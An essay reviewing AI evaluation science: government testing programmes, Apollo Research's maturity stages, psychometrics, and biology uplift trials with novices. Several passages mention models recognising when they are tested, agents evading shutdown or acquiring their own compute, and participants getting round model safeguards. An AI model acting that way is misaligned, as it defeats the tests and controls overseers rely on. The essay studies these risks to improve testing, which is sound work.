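Donors supplied the $50,000. Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* (2026) library, and the November 2026 release came with a stricter policy. Only approved contributors may submit code, and others who find a fault are asked to send the logs that demonstrate it. This should catch more bugs of the kind Anthropic found in BIG-bench, but it also leaves a small group responsible for tests that several governments and companies rely on.

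### Unseen questions and better statistics

Progress on measurement has been more uneven. The UK AI Security Institute has come closest to the research programme Anthropic wanted governments to fund. Its 2025 publications, collected under *Science of Evaluations*, include a protocol for experiments on drawing out a model's ability, a statistical method for checking automated graders, and a case study in reading transcripts of agents' runs, a practice that would have exposed the BBQ error within minutes.

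Testers have dealt with leaked questions by keeping new ones secret. In October 2026 Scale AI released results from DualChem, a set of 600 questions about chemistry that could be used for good or harm, which it developed with the US government's testing centre at NIST. Scale has kept the questions secret because, as one of its executives told reporters, models learn to fit widely distributed tests. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reported that the roughly 30 models Scale tested generally got about half the questions right, and the best got about 67%. Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous.

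Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Anthropic could find mislabelled questions in MMLU because the benchmark is public. Scale had evaluators with doctoral-level training review DualChem, but outsiders can't check for errors the evaluators missed.

NIST has also started something like the leaderboard. In a programme that began in July 2026, companies submit models for testing on unseen data, and NIST (2026) promised to show them how their models compare with others on the same data and metrics. But the first three tasks, described in NIST's *AI Technology Evaluation (AITE)*, involve analysing images for quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none of them tests for a dangerous ability.

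### Classified testing and the flow of results

The US government has done much of what Anthropic wanted on classified testing. In May 2026 NIST's testing centre, then called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and since renamed, signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, so testers are less likely to mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge. The agreements allow testing in classified settings, and experts from across government can take part.

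A month later, in *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, President Trump ordered the National Security Agency (NSA), the Treasury and other agencies to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Developers may volunteer models for up to 30 days of government access before giving them to other trusted partners. The order contains no legal safe harbour. It requires agencies to share assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so officials may still decide that a developer cannot know what cleared testers found, as Anthropic worried in 2023.

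The director of the NSA helps to set the standard under this order and decides which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objected that no outsider can catch errors, and proposed that federally funded research centres check the work. Secrecy makes sense for test questions that might help an attacker, but it is harder to justify for the rules of the process. The White House finalised its voluntary testing framework in August 2026 but had not published it by 10 September, CBS News reported in *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. In November, the administration declined to hand over key documents about the framework, despite an agreement reached after a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

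The NIST centre has also stopped publishing its findings. At the end of June 2026 Republican senator Ted Budd wrote to the White House about reports that officials had told it to. His letter, in the Office of Senator Ted Budd's *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (2026), pointed out that published findings help other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models. By November the centre was still not publishing and had no permanent head, and officials had recently asked its leaders to report informally to a White House office. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to an Associated Press story carried as ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

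The British institute may lose access as well. In September 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reported that the administration wanted American officials to examine new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI* (Kelly, 2026) noted that Anthropic had declined twice within a month to submit a model to the institute.

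Because government results are unpublished, the public has to rely mostly on what companies choose to disclose. In September 2026, the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* went further, arguing that safety claims rest entirely on companies' own tests or on assessors the companies pick. "Entirely" is too strong given the 40 government evaluations, but few people outside government and the companies can read them.

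## Apollo Research's model of how a testing field matures

In October 2023 Anthropic listed difficulties with evaluation. In January 2024 Apollo Research fitted such difficulties into a general account of how a field of testing matures. Its post began with product testing. Manufacturers bend shoes repeatedly to see when the material fails, and aircraft makers test materials for fatigue and for how they behave at different temperatures and humidities. Nobody could test a language model with comparable confidence, because small changes in wording could change the scores, so the post called evaluation "much more an art than a science". It was a call to action and did not offer a worked-out solution.

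### Three stages, dated by aviation

According to Apollo Research, most scientific and engineering fields turn exploratory research into rigorous standards, and industry norms and laws are then based on those standards. Apollo divided this process into three stages and matched each to a period in the history of flight.

| Stage | How far people agree | Aviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nascent | Very little. Researchers explore methods and define basic terms. | The early 20th century, when pioneers mainly wanted planes to fly reliably at all |
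| Maturing | Companies, academics, auditors, lawmakers and civil society share informal norms, which cannot yet support comprehensive laws. | About 1920 to 1950, including the US Air Commerce Act of 1926 and the 1944 agreement that created the International Civil Aviation Organization |
| Mature | The field has formal standards, best practices and statistical estimates of confidence. | After about 1960, when statistical analysis began to back safety standards and regulators enforced more detailed rules |

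Apollo Research calls a mature field "ready for law", meaning that people widely agree on the testing techniques and have settled what follows from any particular result. A field can meet the first condition without the second, because even an excellent test does not determine what people should do about its result.

The post did not call all AI evaluation new. Researchers working on fairness and accountability had audited systems for years and had developed voluntary standards such as model cards, which document how a model performs for different groups of people. Benchmarks had driven machine learning since its early days. The new part was testing for dangerous capabilities, which company policies relied on. In its comments to NIST, Apollo Research also observed that few authoritative definitions existed and asked the agency to write standard ones for evaluation, red teaming and benchmarking.

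### What a mature field could answer

Apollo Research listed six questions that a mature field should be able to answer:

1. What precisely does an evaluation measure, and do people agree that this is a good way to measure it?
2. How much of the range of possible inputs does it cover?
3. Do the results hold under different conditions and in other contexts?
4. How can testers get the same result when they run the test again?
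5. Does the test support a statistical guarantee, for example that a bad outcome will occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 normal uses?
6. How accurately do results on current systems predict the behaviour of future ones?

It then reduced the research agenda to two root questions: whether testers are measuring the right quantity, and how far they can trust the result.

Apollo Research used violent language to illustrate the difficulty of measuring the right quantity. Testers may collect the most obvious cases and miss subtler forms of violence. Apollo Research suggested attacking the definition of violent language, perhaps with automated help, to find the cases it gets wrong. Testers also have to decide whether to measure a model's average or worst behaviour.

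To make results trustworthy, Apollo Research wanted testers to be able to report that a model is above an allowed threshold with a p-value below 0.00001. A p-value is the probability of seeing a result at least this extreme if the model were really below the threshold. Physicists sometimes require a stricter five standard deviations, or about 1 in 3.5 million. But a p-value accounts only for chance. Anthropic's unresponsive models would have scored 0 on the BBQ bias test however often the company repeated it, so the result would have looked statistically very strong. A field could therefore do very well on the second root question while failing the first.

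The post also suggested quantifying safety by measuring how much computing power testers must use before a model first shows a given behaviour. On an online forum where Apollo Research had also published the post, one reader objected that computation is not the same as the power of a search, which might be better measured in bits. A defender of the idea replied that computation at least puts very different methods, such as rewriting prompts and retraining the model, on one scale, but conceded that an undiscovered method might always need less computation, so the measurement could not guarantee safety.

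### What psychometrics and metrology count as progress

Aviation is only one possible model. Psychometrics, the science of mental testing, is closer in subject to capability evaluations because both infer hidden abilities from answers to questions. According to *Machine Psychometrics* (2026), psychometrics earned its credibility through decades of refining concepts, checking individual questions, studying reliability and arguing about validity, rather than through any single test.

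Burden, a Cambridge researcher, distinguished performance from capability in *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024). Suppose one system solves 80% of a set of mazes and another solves 50%. The first is probably better, but the mazes might all be trivial, and we can't tell from the scores how either system would handle a bigger maze. A capability measure would instead be, for example, the size of the largest maze a system can reliably solve.

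Item response theory, a standard psychometric method, makes this kind of measurement possible by estimating the difficulty of each task. In its simplest form, the probability that a test-taker of ability θ solves a task of difficulty b is 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b)). A test-taker succeeds half the time when ability equals difficulty, and about 88% of the time when ability is two units higher. Progress in this tradition means that estimated ability correctly predicts results on tasks the test-taker has not seen.

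In May 2026, the US government's testing centre at NIST used the method to combine benchmark results for DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, and concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported that the model was competitive on the benchmarks DeepSeek had published but did worse on an unseen set that the centre had committed to in advance.

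But psychometricians usually estimate difficulty from how a large, fairly stable population performs. There are few leading AI models, and developers replace them often. Tests also lose their meaning when given to a different kind of test-taker. Since the 1990s, computer programs have outperformed most people on Raven's Progressive Matrices, a pattern-completion test that is a good indicator of human reasoning ability, and nobody concluded that those programs could reason about anything else. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Conclusion* to its textbook on AI measurement adds that researchers still disagree about what "reasoning" means for a machine, so studies of validity have no agreed definition to test against.

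Testers can grade many dangerous-capability tasks without such a theory, but they need one to infer from a success what else the agent could do.

Metrology, the science of measurement, is stricter still. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes a spectrum from pragmatic measurement to measurement in which numbers represent real relations between objects, as with length, mass and time. Most of metrology lies at the latter end. A metrologist would count a shared unit as progress, but history suggests that people can measure a quantity before they fully understand it. Weidinger and colleagues recalled that early thermometers disagreed with one another, which showed instrument makers how much depended on finding a reliable liquid. Attempts to calibrate thermometers then taught scientists what temperature was. If AI follows the same course, testers will have to work on Apollo Research's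 first and second root questions together rather than in sequence.

Measurement depends on agreement more than the physical sciences might suggest. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) points out that many scales and units rest on consensus, which supports the weight Apollo Research gave to shared norms. In AI evaluation, people increasingly have to agree on the graders too. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) described some new benchmarks as "less like thermometers and more like courtrooms", because people or other models have to argue over whether a task succeeded. Researchers have begun to audit these graders as measuring instruments.

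### Drugs, cars and the evidence of accidents

Weidinger and colleagues made the fullest comparison with safety testing. They thought a science should have theories that yield testable hypotheses, instruments whose results are consistent and hold beyond the laboratory, and methods that improve. They also drew three lessons from older fields: a metric should track real-world risk, testers should keep refining it, and the institutions that do the work should be funded.

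Drug testing shows how a metric can track real risk. Companies test a drug in stages before selling it, and doctors, patients and manufacturers then report side effects to public databases. These reports helped to reveal heart inflammation after COVID-19 vaccination, which led to a warning and an adjusted dosage recommendation for males aged 12 to 17. Car safety shows how metrics can be refined. The industry first blamed drivers and responded with lessons, licences and drink-driving laws. When accidents kept rising, attention moved to seatbelts and how well a car protects the people in it. European rules later included pedestrians and cyclists.

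Weidinger and colleagues see progress as a working loop between testing and use. For example, if users often misunderstand code that a model wrote correctly, testers should start checking how readable the code is. This loop barely existed by December 2023, since fewer than 6% of evaluations of generative AI considered how people and systems interact. Testing is also expensive. One run of Stanford's HELM on 30 models cost $38,000 in fees and took 20,000 hours of processor time, even though Anthropic and Microsoft provided their models for free.

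The loop depends on incidents that are frequent and small enough to learn from. Cyberattacks provide many, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes steep growth in this kind of misuse. Nobody could responsibly wait for a few engineered pandemics to calibrate a biology test, so testers of biological risk have to rely on substitutes such as harmless laboratory tasks. The drug model therefore fits their work least well, even though their subject is the closest to drugs.

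Individual studies can also be classified by maturity. *Responsible Evaluation of AI for Mental Health* (2026) sorts research into exploratory, validation and deployment stages. Of 60 randomly chosen papers, 68% were exploratory, 32% had reached validation, and none had reached deployment, where researchers assess a system in its real setting. Apollo Research gave no comparable count of dangerous-capability evaluations alongside its stages, which makes it harder to settle how mature the field is.

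### Where the comparison with aircraft breaks down

Forum readers who discussed the post found several weaknesses in the analogy. One observed that aviation engineers mostly want guaranteed minimums, such as a distance that a plane can safely fly. They do not need to know the distance it could never exceed, but testers of dangerous capabilities often need that kind of maximum.

Another reader argued that planes are safe because engineers know the conditions they will fly in, design for them and keep the planes within them. A few factors, such as temperature, pressure, humidity and speed, account for most of the variation that matters. People use language models in situations that differ in far more ways. The reader concluded that developers should restrict where a model operates and gather strong evidence that it is safe there.

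Apollo Research answered that aviation does set limits on failure, for instance by estimating that a wing material will break once in 10 million flight miles within a given temperature range. It agreed that aircraft are simpler but thought testers should still try to capture most of the variation, while pursuing other approaches in case this proved impossible. The reply is a good defense of statistical bounds, but they hold only within stated conditions, and a developer can enforce those conditions only on a model it controls. Anyone can run a model with published weights in any setting, and the Singapore Consensus estimates that such models are 3 to 12 months behind the leading closed ones.

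Aircraft engineers can also use physics to calculate how a larger wing will behave before anyone builds it, whereas AI developers have no theory for predicting what a larger model will be able to do. One forum reader thought the post should have made prediction its central goal, and warned that it could leave the impression that the field needed standardised numbers to talk to serious people. Apollo Research replied that the post would have done more harm than good if readers took this away, and that better understanding mattered because it allowed better predictions.

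There has been some progress of this kind. In *An opinionated evals reading list*, Apollo Research's head, Marius Hobbhahn, chose a 2024 paper by Ruan and colleagues as the most exciting work in the science of evals to date. The paper showed that a few underlying factors account for much of how models score on many benchmarks, and that researchers can use these factors to predict the scores of larger models in the same family. This observed regularity is useful as long as the next model resembles the last, but it does not explain the scores the way aerodynamics explains lift.

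AI also differs from aviation in pace. Aviation had about three decades for its middle stage. The UK AI Security Institute warned in May 2026, according to the *2026 May "AI Evaluation" Digest*, that the length of the cyber tasks models complete on their own was doubling about every 4.7 months, or growing nearly sixfold in a year, and it thought this growth was accelerating. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026) argues that testing methods have to become more complex as systems become more capable, which suggests a series of stages with no settled last one. A forum reader, drawing on the philosopher Thomas Kuhn, raised the related possibility that a science that looks mature may be missing something and need another breakthrough.

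Finally, aviation is a more favourable comparison than the motor industry, because a wing does not change its behaviour when an inspector is present, as some cars have done. Volkswagen's engines switched to a cleaner mode in the laboratory and emitted up to 40 times the permitted American level of nitrogen oxides on the road. Gal, who had helped to run a contest for software that finds brain tumours in scans, concluded that testers should always assume someone wants to defeat their test. A rule that penalised only false alarms would have rewarded software that never reported a tumour, and after each round the organisers had to close loopholes that competitors had found. Volkswagen's engineers built their deception on purpose, but a language model may be able to recognise a test without its developer intending it. The Singapore Consensus now treats this ability as a major practical problem.

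### Laws and promises that came early

Aviation had laws before it was "ready for law". By Apollo Research's dates, the Air Commerce Act came more than thirty years before the mature stage. In American car safety, much of the field grew out of legislation. Congress passed a safety act in 1966, and the federal agency it led to set standards, measured cars against them and, by the early 1980s, had brought about the recall of millions of vehicles and tyres. Weidinger and colleagues treat such institutions as a cause of good testing.

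AI law has also come before agreed testing methods. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation* noted that the EU AI Act uses "evaluation" to mean both measuring a model's capabilities (Article 51) and identifying systemic risks (Article 55). Lawmakers wrote both articles before evaluators had agreed on how to do either. How much this matters depends on what a law requires. A law that fixed a pass mark on a named test would lock in a weak test. California's Senate Bill 53 avoids this but lets developers choose their own tests.

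Companies jumped ahead in another way. With its 50% replication trigger, Anthropic settled the consequences of a test result before testers had agreed on how to measure the ability. Apollo Research used "ready for law" to mean that both were settled.

Testers can shorten some of the early work by borrowing methods from other fields, as NIST's centre did with item response theory, but they cannot borrow a record of how their tests' scores relate to later events. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (2024) expected that calibrating safety tests and standards would take many years and would happen while the technology was in use.

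Governments have begun to reach informal agreement, the mark of the maturing stage. The UK AISI belongs to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a ten-member group founded in November 2024 that has held workshops to find out where evaluators agree. In July 2026 the network published the *NAAIMES Best Practice Document*, its guidance on designing, running and debugging tests. The guidance covers only automated evaluations, in which software or another model grades the answers, so it leaves out much of the expert red teaming that judgements about weapons depend on.

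### The charge of reinventing the wheel

Researchers who had studied AI evaluation for years supported the call for a science but commented on its history and on repeating work that had already been done. Hernández-Orallo, a Cambridge professor, had published a book in 2017 on evaluating natural and artificial intelligence. In July 2024 Burden argued more fully that AI researchers had mostly ignored more than a century of work on measuring the abilities of humans and other animals.

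Burden also thought "evals" meant something narrower than evaluation. In practice, testers looked for faults and developers trained the model to remove them, which produced a new black box that needed testing again. He worried that the catchy name and the influence of large companies would lead governments to treat this approach as the whole subject. He added that a cynic might say evals set a lower bar for showing that a model is safe. *Paradigms of AI Evaluation*, which Burden and Hernández-Orallo wrote with two colleagues, later sorted more than 125 papers into six traditions and found that these had often developed in isolation and used conflicting vocabularies.

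The charge is partly fair. Apollo Research credited earlier work on fairness, auditing and benchmarks, and cited a guide to running cognitive tests on language models. But when it urged evaluators to learn from other disciplines, its example was the five-standard-deviation standard in physics, and it did not mention psychometrics, which has studied for far longer whether a test measures the right quantity.

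Still, testers could not have adopted the older methods unchanged, as Burden's own examples show. Psychologists let newly hatched chicks grow attached to a plastic cylinder, then hid it, and found that the chicks knew it still existed. An AI system forms no such attachment, so a tester would have to invent a different experiment. Much of the earlier work on AI reported average scores on fixed sets of tasks, but a tester of dangerous capabilities needs to know the most a model can do for someone determined to misuse it.

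### Whether "evals" are one thing

A forum reader suggested replacing the word "eval" with "experiment" throughout the post, to show how much ground it covered. The reader separated propensity tests from capability tests, and divided capability tests according to who is trying:

- the model itself, if it were secretly pursuing its own goals
- people using the tools available today
- people using the tools of a few years from now, if the model were widely available

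Answering one of these questions does little to answer the others. A model that users cannot get to help with a weapon today might help with one after three years of better tools. The reader thought the post would have been clearer if it had called for a science of capability evaluations alone.

Apollo Research partly agreed. It had found the idea hard to scope and thought that progress required defining such subcategories. But it defended the broad title because a narrower one would raise the question of why propensity tests were exempt, and because testers need a reason to trust their results whatever they are testing.

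Another reader thought the post focused too much on proving that a model could never do something. The reader suggested that a striking demonstration of a dangerous ability might be enough to move governments, so testers could concentrate on finding one quickly. Apollo Research replied that it cared about both, and that better science would improve demonstrations too. It also expected people to treat a failure to find dangerous abilities as reassurance, whatever the testers said, especially when a release depended on the result.

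The defence of the broad title works well for Apollo Research's question about trust, since every kind of test needs repeatable results. It works less well for the three stages, because different kinds of test mature at different speeds. The Singapore Consensus calls the science of preventing AI-generated child abuse imagery comparatively mature and considers standardisation and adoption the main obstacles there. Its research priorities still include developing evaluations that work on models that can tell when they are being tested.

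## Whether the tests measure the danger they stand for

Apollo Research's first root question was whether testers measure the right quantity. This is usually called validity, the degree to which a test score reflects the ability or danger that people take it to stand for.

In a 2025 call for proposals, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy expected models that score high on a valid test to do well at the real activity, and models that score low to do badly. An evaluation meant to rule out a dangerous capability needs only its low scores to be trustworthy, so a crude quiz was adequate as long as models failed it.

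### The chain from a threat to a score

Testers get from a feared event to a number in five steps, and they can go wrong at each one. Suppose they fear that a model could help someone with no laboratory training make a dangerous virus.

1. Testers choose a threat model, an account of who might cause the harm, with what resources and by what route. If they picture a lone beginner and the likelier attacker is a trained biologist, they will test the wrong kind of help.
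2. They divide the route into stages, such as planning, getting materials, laboratory work and release. They may leave out the stage at which most attempts would fail.
3. They decide which abilities each stage demands. They may think a procedure takes years of practice when a patient beginner can learn it from a video, or the reverse.
4. They choose a task to stand for each ability. A written question about a failed experiment may stand for coaching a confused beginner, even though the expert who wrote it has already picked out the details that matter.
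5. They turn performance into a score and decide what score would be alarming. The scoring rule may hide partial progress, and nobody may know what the number means for the real event.

Careful work at the end of this chain cannot repair a mistake near the beginning. For example, a well-written and well-graded quiz about planning gives no information about laboratory work. When METR published its first protocol in March 2024, it was unsure about the early steps: how autonomous AI agents might cause harm, how the world would respond to an attack, and which abilities an agent would need.

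### The RAND and OpenAI trials of 2024

An uplift trial tests how much a model helps people do a task, which a quiz of the model's knowledge doesn't measure. Researchers randomly assign participants to use either the internet alone or the internet and a model, then compare how well the two groups do. In January 2024, RAND and OpenAI each published an uplift trial about biological weapons.

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) reports RAND's trial of two unnamed models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played attackers, ranging from a doomsday cult to a private military company, in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet and two teams also had a model. The teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours per member, to write a plan.

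Eight experts, four in biology and four in security, scored each plan from 1 to 9 for biological and for operational feasibility. RAND combined the two scores by taking the square root of their product, so that a high score on one could not fully make up for a low score on the other. A plan that scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations got 2.37, whereas an ordinary average would have been 2.88. Teams with a model averaged 3.30 and teams without one 3.52. Chance could easily explain the gap (p = 0.64), and the experts rated no plan satisfactory.

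The trial's results depended partly on things other than the models' knowledge. One of the models refused many detailed questions and sent its users back to Google, so its teams' scores also reflected its safeguards. The teams also differed greatly. One internet-only team spent the first page of its plan disputing the premise of its scenario, and because each scenario had only one internet-only team, one weak plan could shift the comparison. Of three extra teams that RAND ran, two had little experience of biology or language models, and their plans ranked lowest and third lowest of all 15. The third was skilled at getting round models' safeguards and scored highest, but Mouton and colleagues credited its diligent reading of scientific papers. Its plan was also scored without the group discussion that lowered the other scores by more than half a point on average.

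OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024) described a trial with 100 people working alone. Half were biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and half had taken at least one university course in biology. OpenAI randomly gave GPT-4 to half of each group. The biologists used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions, so they avoided the refusals that some RAND teams had met. Participants spent about three hours on five tasks, one for each stage of an attack, and outside specialists graded the answers without knowing who had used a model. On a 10-point scale, GPT-4 raised accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

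Walsh (2024) reported in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that critics disputed OpenAI's use of a statistical correction, without which its results would have been significant. He also criticised the grading, which gave participants who missed an early step no credit for later ones. Someone who had nearly everything right could therefore score about the same as someone who had nothing right. The rule is realistic, since an attacker who fails early cannot continue, but it discards evidence about where a model helps.

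The larger limitation is that both trials tested only planning and finding information. Walsh thought both organisations had overstated their conclusions for this reason. OpenAI acknowledged that information alone is not enough to make a weapon. It also didn't know how large a gain would matter, although it treated a score of 8 out of 10 as a sign of increased concern.

### Novices at a computer and at a laboratory bench

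By early 2025 models were doing so well on quizzes that the results were no longer reassuring. OpenAI's o3 outscored 94% of expert virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers problems in laboratory work, even on questions from the experts' own specialities. Two groups of researchers then tested how much of this knowledge beginners got from using models of that generation.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of novices done entirely on computers. Ten people with backgrounds such as English and philosophy alternated between working with models and without them. Another 47, who had studied science or engineering and could program, typically did one long task each, either with models or without them. The trial used eight sets of biology problems, and participants had up to 13 hours for the longest. Those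 with models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four sets that allowed the comparison, novices with models also did better than experts who had only the internet, although the experts had just 15 to 30 minutes per question.

Active Site, a research organisation in Cambridge, Massachusetts, studied the question in a laboratory trial, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The 153 participants, most of them undergraduates, had almost no laboratory experience. The trial ran from June to August 2025, in 39 sessions of four hours. The few earlier trials of laboratory work had been short or had ten participants or fewer. Active Site randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models'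 safety filters switched off. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked.

Participants worked alone on five tasks that resemble parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless virus as a stand-in. Staff trained them in safety and in using language models, but not in biology. They received goals without instructions and had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced each one.

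Four people with models (5.2%) and five without (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. With models, 69% succeeded at growing cells, against 55% without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.059). The group with models also grew cells about six days sooner and got further at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis designed after the fact, Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks and estimated that models multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42. The 95% credible interval ran from 0.74, which would mean models made success less likely, to 2.62.

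Too few people succeeded for the main comparison to be informative. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. At the rates they observed, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a huge effect, but it is compatible with both a doubling of the odds and no effect.

The absolute numbers may be more useful to a tester than the comparison. Karnofsky's tripwire was a chance of more than 10% that a beginner could produce and release a weapon. About 5% of the participants with models completed three simplified tasks in a laboratory that was already equipped. They were probably well short of the tripwire, although they had 156 hours and Karnofsky's attacker had six months.

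The trial also showed that some assumptions about the abilities each stage demands were wrong. Biologists usually learn how to grow cells by working with a mentor, and the organisers expected beginners to find it hard, yet more than half of those without models managed it. Joining pieces of DNA and producing the virus proved much harder than experts and pilot tests had suggested. In a survey, specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 12% of people without models and 27% of people with them would complete the core tasks.

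### Why quizzes and trials disagree

Hong and colleagues gave two explanations with opposite implications. The first is that quizzes overstate how much models help beginners. Experts write the questions in technical language, and beginners often can't notice a model's wrong answer or ask it a better question, as an expert can. Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing and find hard to put into words. Both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model.

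The other explanation is that the trial understated what models could contribute. Two in five of the people with models never uploaded a picture for the model to analyse, and more practised users might have got more help. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gap in computer-based tasks, where models working alone often did better than the novices who used them. But in the laboratory trial, people who used models more were no more likely to succeed at growing cells, so using them more without becoming more skilled did not seem to help.

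*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues, 2026) gives a third explanation, based on a rereading of the participants' conversations and notebooks by a team from RAND and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In one task, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a supplied collection and join them. According to the original coding, 56 people with models had asked for the right pieces, but only 12 finished the task, which suggested that poor manual skill had stopped the rest. However, many of the 56 had asked for other pieces along with the right ones, and their notebooks showed that many then used the wrong ones. In their last attempt, only 29 people used both the right pieces and a suitable method.

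If 12 of 29 succeeded, the success rate for the hands-on part was as high as 41%, not the 21% implied by 12 of 56. The true rate may be lower, because those who chose badly might have failed at the bench anyway, and those who chose well may have been more able. Rodriguez and colleagues concluded that lack of hands-on skill was only part of the problem, because models had often given wrong advice on a step that required no hands-on work. They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes, and expected that a new trial could find more uplift.

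In a post for METR (2026), Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site trial, wrote that the result had led several people to lower their estimates of current risk somewhat. He still warned against relying on trials alone, because participants may be slow to learn how to use models and others may take months to build useful tools around them. He also valued the trial for helping to establish a baseline for what novices can do, which people had disagreed about, so that a gain of, say, 15 percentage points in a later trial would be easier to interpret.

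Shortly before the trial's results appeared, Brent and McKelvey (2025) took the opposite view in a RAND paper, *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*. They argued that safety assessments that rely on tacit knowledge and inadequate benchmarks create a false sense of security. Their evidence included a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to make an explosive. His case shows that a determined amateur can sometimes do difficult practical work, but it involved chemistry rather than biology, and a single success doesn't show how often such attempts succeed.

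For models of mid-2025, the trial is the better evidence about untrained people because it measured what they did, but its conclusion may not hold for newer models. Any lack of uplift caused by poor manual skill would persist as models improved, but developers may already have corrected any wrong advice that contributed. A trial of 2026 models would help to settle how much each cause mattered.

### Tests of general skill, and what a closer link requires

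Tests of autonomous AI agents had a looser connection to danger than the biology trials did. When METR released a set of test tasks in March 2024, one weakness it listed was that they were "not that closely tied to particular threat models". The tasks came closer to measuring the general ability to do engineering and research like a human professional. They included fixing a server, replicating a machine-learning paper and building a phishing site, and METR graded their difficulty by how long an expert would need.

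A low score on a test of general skill helps rule out many threats at once, since an agent that can't fix one server is unlikely to run thousands of them undetected. A high score is much less informative because it doesn't show whether a developer should worry about cyberattacks, automated AI research or an agent that evades shutdown, which call for different safeguards. METR also warned that its protocol would miss a model that could not do much on its own computer but whose advice could greatly increase the number of people able to make a pandemic virus.

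To tie scores to threats, METR wanted to understand more precisely how each disaster might unfold. Its open questions included which abilities an AI system would need to double the pace of AI progress, who would have both the skill and the motive to steal a model and use it for destruction, and how quickly society could respond to a rogue agent. It also wanted separate scores for separate abilities, such as social engineering and software development. It had started by investigating what an AI system would need to acquire, pay for and maintain its own computing hardware at scale.

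Open Philanthropy set out what the tasks should look like:

- Each task should be a bottleneck or a necessary, difficult step in a specific threat model, and resemble work that professionals do, with the same tools where possible.
- Models should have to work out for themselves which smaller tasks are needed, how they relate and how to carry them out in sequence.
- The hardest steps of the threat should be in the test.
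- Depending on the threat, testers should compare the model with both professionals and novices who have had enough time, training and incentive.

A test of a specific attack would measure the danger better than a test of coding, and a test of the attack's hardest step would be better still. Cybench is a set of security puzzles, the hardest of which take people days to solve. Open Philanthropy pointed out that it does not test whether a model can find the rare unknown software flaws that the most capable attackers use.

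These criteria assume that testers know where the bottlenecks are, and the Active Site trial showed that experts can be wrong about this. Trials can help locate the bottlenecks even when their main result is ambiguous. The reanalysis identified a step that many participants got wrong, and testers can check a model's advice about that step on a computer, without a laboratory. Testers could use such findings to write questions about the steps that stopped people, instead of the ones experts find interesting.

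### Why cheap proxies persist

The most valid test of Karnofsky's tripwire would ask volunteers to make and release a weapon, which would be illegal and catastrophic. METR listed legal and ethical restrictions among the reasons realistic tasks are hard to build, along with the cost of computing and human oversight. Even for a harmless substitute, Active Site needed approval from an ethics board and consulted experts on whether it could safely publish. OpenAI withheld most of its tasks and its grading rubrics to avoid informing attackers, which makes it hard for outsiders to judge how well the tasks represented the stages of an attack.

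People and time are scarcer than money for trials like Active Site's. Righetti put the cost of that trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the Virology Capabilities Test and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions. Testers can rerun a benchmark on each new model, but he noted that models now beat most benchmarks within months. The Active Site trial occupied a team of four for over a year, and four new leading models came out while the participants were still in the laboratory. Companies usually have between a few days and a few weeks between finishing a model and planning its release.

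He proposed running trials about twice a year to check the quizzes that companies run on every model between trials. This would work only where a company can tighten safeguards after release, so it would not protect against a model with published weights. The plan also leaves the harder threat models for later. A trial of whether AI helps teams of experts design new weapons would need scarce participants, a definition of success for research that nobody has done before, and stricter oversight.

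Companies rely on tests they can finish in time. According to Zhang and colleagues, novices in Anthropic's trials did notably better with Claude on tasks about acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to the company's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Zhang and colleagues also criticised earlier uplift trials for having as few as 8 to 10 participants.

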